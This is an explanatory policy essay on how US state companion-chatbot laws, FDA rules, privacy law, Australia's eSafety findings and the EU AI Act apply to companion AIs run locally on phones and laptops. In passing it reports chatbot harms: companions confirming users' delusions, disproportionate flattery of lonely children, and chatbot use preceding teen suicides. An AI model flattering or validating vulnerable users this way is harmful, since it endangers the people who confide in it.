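California and New York require anyone who offers an AI companion to have a way to recognise a suicidal user and point them to help. Neither state requires companies to scan companion chats for the police. Software on a phone can meet this requirement without sending the chat anywhere. Whether a law applies to a local companion therefore depends mainly on whether it has an "operator", the word both states use for the person or company responsible.

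### What the companion laws require

California's SB 243, which took effect on January 1, 2026, covers AI systems that give "adaptive, human-like responses" and are "capable of meeting a user's social needs" (LegiScan, *Senate Bill No. 243*, 2025). It defines an operator as a person who makes a companion chatbot platform available to a user in California. The definition doesn't mention servers, so the provider of an app that runs entirely on the phone can qualify.

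Operators must maintain a protocol to keep the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and must publish its details. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. From July 1, 2027, operators must also report the number of referrals to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year. Someone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

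New York's law, which took effect on November 5, 2025, defines a companion more narrowly. According to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700*, it covers only systems that are designed to simulate a sustained human relationship and that remember earlier conversations, ask unprompted questions about emotions, and keep up a dialogue about personal matters. An operator is anyone who "operates for or provides" such a companion to a user. The companion must contain a protocol that makes reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refers the user to a crisis service, according to the New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025). New York doesn't require an annual count, but its attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

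California went further for children on September 10, 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119. The law is named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after using ChatGPT. Most of its duties begin on July 1, 2027. It requires operators that admit children to assess the risks before releasing a companion or substantially changing it (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026). By default, a child's companion can't carry memories between conversations, and the child can use it for at most one hour at a time and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings.

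When an operator determines that a child is in credible and imminent danger, California's statute requires it either to notify a parent whose account is linked or to give the child a quick way to reach a crisis line, which it can do directly through the child's device. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) reported that operators must alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, but the statute lets them offer the crisis line instead.

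MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) lists eleven states with companion laws by the middle of the year, including California and New York. All eleven require a crisis protocol. Connecticut and Rhode Island also cover threats to other people, and Georgia and Washington include self-harm related to eating disorders. Oregon's law, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires crisis referrals and annual filings and lets users sue for $1,000 per violation, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026).

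Congress is working on child safety rules. On June 29, 2026, the House passed the KIDS Act by 267 votes to 117. The bill would require parental controls for chatbots and other products while letting states pass stricter laws (Roll Call, *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage*, 2026). In August, a Senate committee unanimously approved a competing package that would make AI companies offer "family accounts" (Birnbaum, *Meta, Google Online Child Safety Rules Advance in US Senate*, 2026). The two chambers disagree about how much responsibility companies should have for preventing harm, and any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse. A family account would do little for a child using a downloaded model that has no accounts.

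### Complying without reading the chats

A guard model on the phone can detect suicidal messages and display a crisis number, which appears to satisfy the core duty in California and New York. New York's wording suits this design particularly well because it requires the protocol to be in the companion itself.

California's annual count of referrals is harder for a local app to provide. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims advises that operators will need logs and records to tally referrals accurately. A local app could send its developer a number without any text, but that number is sensitive if the developer can link it to one person. Splitting each phone's count between two organisations would give an exact total without revealing individual counts. Randomised answers would give only an estimate, and SB 243 calls for "the number of times" the operator made a referral. With either method, the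 total would omit phones that stay offline. The statute doesn't address these cases.

Under SB 1119, an operator that has alerted a parent, or knows that a child has died or seriously hurt themselves because of the chats, must preserve for at least three years any record showing the risk. A developer whose app never uploads chats has no such record, and the word "preserve" suggests that it need not create one. The only copy of the chats may be on a phone that the child can wipe.

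A local developer can mostly avoid this problem by connecting children to a crisis line instead of alerting parents. The developer would then have to preserve records only if it learned of a death or serious self-harm in some other way. The same option lets a hosted service such as ChatGPT comply without telling a parent, even when it has the parent's email address and strong evidence of danger.

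Operators also have to account for users' ages. SB 1119 lets them rely on an age signal from the phone's operating system or app store, so a local app doesn't need to collect a passport or a face scan. An operator that doesn't want to know users' ages can instead treat everyone as a child, but this would severely restrict a companion. The app couldn't remember earlier conversations or express romantic interest, and an adult would face the two-hour limit until the operator knew they weren't a child.

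### A downloaded model, a companion app and a phone

The table applies the California and New York laws to three local arrangements. These are interpretations of the statutes, and no court appears to have ruled on any of them.

| Who | California | New York | Does compliance need the chats? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person who downloads open weights for herself | Almost certainly not an operator | Not an operator with a "user" to protect | No duties apply |
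| A developer selling a companion app with a local model | Almost certainly an operator | An operator, if the app meets the three-part definition | No for the crisis protocol; California also wants a count |
| A phone maker with a built-in model | Unclear; depends on what the phone's own assistant does | Probably exempt if it sells the assistant as a productivity tool | No for the crisis protocol, if it is covered |

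Suppose a woman downloads Gemma 4, writes a personality for it and talks to it on her laptop. She makes the companion available only to herself, so it would make little sense to treat her as an operator under California's statute. Under New York's statute, a companion's operator can't also be its "user", so if she is the operator, the law has nobody to protect. The answer might change if she ran the companion on a home server for her friends, because neither statute exempts hobbyists.

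It is less clear whether the companies that supplied her are operators. Google published the weights and Hugging Face hosted them, but California's definition requires a "natural language interface", which a file of numbers doesn't have. LM Studio supplies a chat window, and with Gemma loaded it is arguably capable of meeting someone's social needs. Its maker could reply that the program comes with neither the model nor the personality, and is closer to a web browser than a companion. New York's requirement that the system be designed to simulate a relationship would probably exclude all three companies.

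Legal duties are more likely to apply to someone who publishes a model retrained to act as a devoted girlfriend. SB 1119 may help cover such a person because it drops the word "platform" and applies to anyone who makes a companion chatbot available. But it uses SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot, which could still exclude a model without an interface.

An app developer that sells an offline companion has the clearest duties because it provides the whole product. It has to build in crisis detection and referrals and enforce the time and memory limits for children, all of which the phone can do.

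How these duties apply to a local app is uncertain in detail because the laws assume a continuing service. An operator must "maintain" its protocol, but a user may keep an old version of the app offline for years, with a crisis number that no longer works. Neither law specifies whether the developer must force an update. SB 1119's emergency duty begins when "the operator determines" that a child is in danger, but in a local app the software makes that determination without the company's knowledge. A cautious developer would assume that the software's decision counts as the operator's and have the app connect the child to a crisis line automatically.

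Google's AICore supplies Gemini Nano to other companies' apps. If one of those apps is a companion, its developer is the obvious operator, and Google is more like a parts supplier. The phone's own assistant is harder to classify. California's SB 243 exempts stand-alone voice-activated speakers that don't sustain a relationship, but a phone isn't a stand-alone speaker. A phone assistant that remembered personal conversations and replied warmly could meet the law's definition of a companion chatbot, even if its maker marketed it for tasks such as setting alarms. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* warns that whether the law applies to general-purpose products may depend on subjective questions, such as when an interaction is "sustained".

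Other states are less strict with phone makers. MultiState found that most of the enacted laws exempt virtual assistants and AI features embedded in other software. McQue (2026) reported in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that technology companies are trying to shape state rules to exclude some key products.

### When a companion becomes a medical device

US law treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat, cure or prevent a disease or other condition, regardless of where it runs. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges intent from advertising, labels and the product's design. A companion that promises to help people relax or feel less lonely is probably a wellness product. If the same app promised to treat depression, it would probably be a device, even if it never connected to the internet.

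Some apps fall between the two categories. The FDA has said that it doesn't intend to enforce device rules against some low-risk apps, such as one that helps people with diagnosed depression or anxiety practise coping skills. State laws require companions to detect suicidal messages, which is harder to classify because it looks somewhat like diagnosis. Showing a crisis number probably doesn't make a companion a medical device, but advertising that it can predict suicide might.

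On November 6, 2025, the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee met to discuss generative AI for mental health. The agency had authorised more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices by then, but none that used generative AI for mental health. It asked the committee about a hypothetical prescription chatbot that would give therapy to adults with major depression, and then about versions sold without a prescription or used by children. Members, whose advice doesn't bind the FDA, wanted clinical evidence, a way to bring in a human during a crisis, and monitoring after release.

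In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on general wellness products, mainly giving makers of wearable sensors more freedom. The guidance still uses intended use to separate wellness products from medical devices. This leaves a gap for companions, because someone can use an app as a therapist even if its maker never calls it one.

Developers also have a reason to market their apps as wellness products rather than medical devices. Woebot, a therapy chatbot with largely scripted replies, closed its app in June 2025, and its founder partly blamed the cost and difficulty of FDA authorisation. A company can avoid that cost by describing much the same conversations as "support". The rules may therefore discourage the developers most willing to run a clinical trial.

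### Learning about failures after release

A medical device manufacturer still has duties after the sale. It must report to the FDA within 30 days of learning that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also handle complaints and report recalls made to reduce a health risk.

These duties don't require the manufacturer to monitor its customers. A thermometer maker learns about a faulty batch from complaints, without knowing who has a fever. The maker of a local therapy app could also rely on complaints, using a reporting button and a phone number for relatives, although users whose companions confirm their delusions are unlikely to complain.

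Updates to an approved device can also need approval. Since 2022, US law has let a manufacturer get approval for certain future changes when it gets approval for the device. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan, which describes the expected changes, how it will test them and what risks they bring. It can then make those changes without applying again each time.

A therapy chatbot's plan for changes might allow retraining whenever the share of missed crises rises above a set level. A hosted service could estimate that share from its conversations, but the developer of a local chatbot would need test data, voluntary reports or anonymous counts. The developer could still use the plan for routine changes, such as new crisis numbers. A local copy stays as the FDA reviewed it until someone updates it, but if a user retrains the model, the manufacturer's tests no longer apply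 to it.

SB 1119 offers a partial alternative for companions that aren't medical devices. Operators must let third parties report safety incidents involving children, and California's attorney general must set up a public complaint system by January 1, 2028. A mother who finds disturbing chats on her son's phone could report them through either channel, and the developer would learn about the problem without monitoring anyone.

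### State limits on AI therapy

Some states restrict AI therapy directly. Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, passed in August 2025, bars anyone from offering therapy to the public, "including through the use of Internet-based artificial intelligence", unless a licensed professional conducts it. A licensed therapist can use AI for administrative work, and for some other support with the client's consent, but can't let it make treatment decisions or communicate therapeutically with clients. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $10,000.

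The ban covers local apps too. The phrase "Internet-based" follows "including", so it gives an example of what is banned without limiting the ban to online services. A company selling an offline "AI therapist" in Illinois would be offering therapy without a licensed professional, but a woman who tells her own copy of Gemma to act like a therapist offers nothing to the public. The act also exempts self-help material that doesn't claim to be therapy, so how a company describes its app matters as much here as it does at the FDA.

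Nevada and Tennessee focus on such claims. Tennessee's law bars AI systems from presenting themselves as licensed mental health professionals, according to Orrick. That rule is easier to apply to a packaged app than to an open-weight model, because a user can make the model call itself a psychologist.

California's SB 1119 bars a companion chatbot from trying to diagnose or treat a child unless it is designed for that purpose and regulated both as a medical device and under HIPAA, the main US medical privacy law. An app that keeps everything on the phone may fall outside HIPAA because nobody else receives the data, so the exception, read literally, could exclude the more private product.

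### Privacy laws that favour local processing

HIPAA covers health insurers, most doctors and hospitals, and the companies that handle patient data for them, so whether it protects a statement depends on who holds it. If a patient tells her psychiatrist, "I don't see the point of tomorrow," the note in her file is normally protected. HIPAA usually doesn't apply if she types the same sentence to Character.AI, because the company isn't treating her and doesn't work for anyone who is. HIPAA also doesn't protect a chat saved only on her laptop, but no company has a copy of that chat to disclose.

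The FTC fills part of this gap. It can act when a company breaks its privacy promises, as it did against BetterHelp, and its Health Breach Notification Rule requires many health apps outside HIPAA to tell users about unauthorised disclosures. These powers mostly apply after data has been disclosed improperly. If a local companion uploads nothing, its developer has far fewer privacy promises that it could break.

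But the FTC also wants companies to watch for harm. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including Character.AI, Meta and OpenAI, to explain how they test and monitor their companions' effects on children and what they do with users' conversations. A company could reasonably read this as a warning not to know too little about its users or keep too much of their data.

Two Washington State laws create a similar tension. The My Health My Data Act, which took effect for most companies in March 2024, covers consumer health data outside HIPAA. A company needs consent to collect such data beyond what its service requires, and collecting includes inferring, so a provider whose classifier marks a user as suicidal has collected health data about her. The state's new companion law requires providers to look for signs that a user is suicidal. A provider can comply with both laws, because a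 crisis check can be a necessary part of the service, but it would have a weaker case for keeping the result for years or using it to choose advertisements. If the check runs on the phone and its result stays there, the developer arguably hasn't collected anything.

Under Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), companies may process only the personal data they need for a stated purpose, and must design their products with that limit in mind. Hosted companions can still be legal, since a large model may need a server and safety may be a legitimate purpose, but a provider must justify keeping years of transcripts when a short note would do. In 2025, Italy's data protection authority fined Replika's developer €5 million, finding among other things that it lacked a valid legal basis for processing users' data. Someone who runs a companion purely for personal use is exempt from the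 GDPR.

### What Australia's regulator found

Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, can make companies explain what they do to keep users safe. On October 16, 2025, it sent notices to Character.AI, Chai, Chub AI and Nomi covering the previous three months. The companies' answers, in eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*, show that some hosted services did little with their access to users' chats.

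| Practice, July to September 2025 | Character.AI | Chai | Chub AI | Nomi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directed users to help when it detected self-harm in their prompts | Yes | No | No | No |
| Had staff dedicated to trust and safety or moderation | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Had robust age checks | No | No | No | No |

Character.AI received 642 confirmed user reports about self-harm worldwide, while Chai received 28 and Nomi 2. These numbers mostly reflect the services' size and how easily people could report a problem, so they don't show that Nomi was safer. Nomi's penalty for repeatedly trying to generate child abuse material was a seven-day suspension, which eSafety considered inadequate.

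The companies answered these questions themselves, and some have since changed their practices. Chai told eSafety about new steps to redirect harmful prompts. The findings still weaken the argument that a hosted companion is safer because its provider can intervene. In that period, a suicidal Nomi user gave up her privacy, but the company's detection system did not give her a helpline number.

Chub AI responded to the notice by withdrawing from Australia. That stopped ordinary access to the site, but Chub is also a library of characters that people can download and load into other programs. An Australian who had already saved a character could keep talking to it on a local model, and eSafety would then have nobody to send a notice to.

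### Open models under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for models and for the products built with them. Developers of open-weight models that meet the Act's conditions for free and open-source release can skip some of the technical documentation, though they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data. If a model poses a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above a very high level of training computation, its developer loses this exemption and must track and report serious incidents. A model small enough to run on a phone is unlikely to reach that level, even if it gives poor crisis advice.

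Some of the Act's rules still apply to a companion released as free software. The Act bans systems that use manipulation or exploit vulnerabilities, such as those due to age, in ways that cause or are likely to cause significant harm. Chatbots must also tell people they are talking to AI, unless that is obvious, and an app developer can do this with a sentence on the screen. A person who uses a model for purely private purposes doesn't have the duties that the Act places on businesses using AI.

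The Act has no equivalent of California's crisis protocol. Europeans who use a local companion are therefore protected by strong privacy law and a ban on serious manipulation, but they have no general right to a companion that recognises a suicidal message.

### Reporting child abuse material

US federal law requires online service providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material to NCMEC, the national clearing house, once they know about it. Since 2024, the duty has also covered child sex trafficking and enticement. A provider that knowingly fails to report can be fined up to $850,000 for a first offence if it has at least 100 million monthly users, or up to $600,000 if it has fewer.

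The law doesn't require providers to search for child sexual abuse material. The provider of a hosted companion must report an abuse image if it finds one in a user's upload, but the developer of a local app who never receives the image has nothing to report. The user still commits a crime by possessing it. If the phone backs the image up to a cloud service, the service's provider may find it and would then have to report it.

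eSafety's findings suggest that hosted companions haven't always used the reporting system either. Neither Chai nor Nomi stated that it reported such material to NCMEC or an enforcement authority. Character.AI reported known abuse material in users' prompts but not newly created material. Moving a companion onto a phone therefore removes a possible source of reports, though the size of the loss depends on how well the hosted service was looking.

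### Regulating products, downloads and app stores

Since nobody can supervise a private local conversation without breaking its privacy, some proposals apply to the product before the conversation starts.

Design rules are the easiest to apply to an app with a built-in model. SB 1119 forbids companions from expressing romantic interest in children, discouraging them from taking breaks, or encouraging them to hide their use from parents. A regulator can check compliance by buying the app and posing as a child.

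Some of the rules are vague, however. SB 1119 also bans flattery that is "disproportionate to the context", and people will disagree about how much praise is too much for a lonely child. Free speech groups object more broadly. Carolyn Iodice of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression told Roll Call that the First Amendment doesn't let the government "redesign the architecture" of places where people speak. She was criticising the KIDS Act as a whole, but the argument would be even stronger against a rule limiting which characters an adult may talk to at home.

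Liability would let companies choose the design but make them pay for some of the harm. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims to proceed against Character.AI over the suicide of 14-year-old Sewell Setzer. She declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court decided the question. The AI LEAD Act, which senators introduced in September 2025, would let people sue AI developers under federal product liability rules.

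The EU's new Product Liability Directive will go further for products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. It treats software as a product and counts medically recognised psychological harm as an injury. Free software developed outside any commercial activity is exempt, but a company that builds a free model into a paid companion can be liable for the model's defects. This division is sensible because the company selling the companion has the money and the opportunity to test it, and a volunteer who shares a model may lack both.

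Liability has drawbacks for both privacy and open models. A company facing lawsuits may want to keep every transcript to defend itself. If it makes local software, it may argue that the user altered the model, and the family suing it would have to find the original file to prove otherwise. Developers may also stop publishing weights if they could be liable for every altered copy. A fair rule would hold developers responsible for the version they released, and hold anyone who removes its crisis training and sells the result responsible for the altered version.

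**Rules for distribution** would apply to sites that host models. Australia already has a standard for "model distribution platforms", but it covers material such as child abuse and terrorist content, not weak suicide prevention. A similar rule for companions could require sites to display crisis test results beside any model that its publisher presents as a friend or partner. This would help people choose a model without anyone needing to know what they typed. But a publisher could avoid the rule by uploading the same weights without that description.

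App stores could require a companion to pass crisis tests, respect the phone's age signal and display a helpline. California's age system already gives them part of this role. The main objection is that this approach affects everyone who uses a phone, not just people with companions. In December 2025, a federal judge temporarily blocked a Texas law that would have made app stores verify users' ages, finding that it probably violated the First Amendment.

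Age rules worry privacy groups too. Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation argued that the KIDS Act would push services towards collecting driver's licences or facial scans, Roll Call reported. A phone that shares only an age range avoids the worst of this privacy risk. *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family* (Mullin, 2026) objects to another federal bill on the grounds that families differ in how they want to supervise a teenager.

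Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, also opposes age verification and blanket bans. Writing for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, Ambrose prefers transparency, parental controls and safeguards aimed at documented harms. Those measures can work on a phone, but a parent has to turn the controls on, and the teenagers at greatest risk may not have a parent who will do that.

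App store rules also give Apple and Google power over companies that compete with their own assistants. If a store required an expensive test for every companion app but exempted the phone's built-in assistant as a productivity tool, users might confide in the product subject to fewer duties. The same test should apply to any assistant that remembers personal conversations and offers emotional support, whoever makes it.
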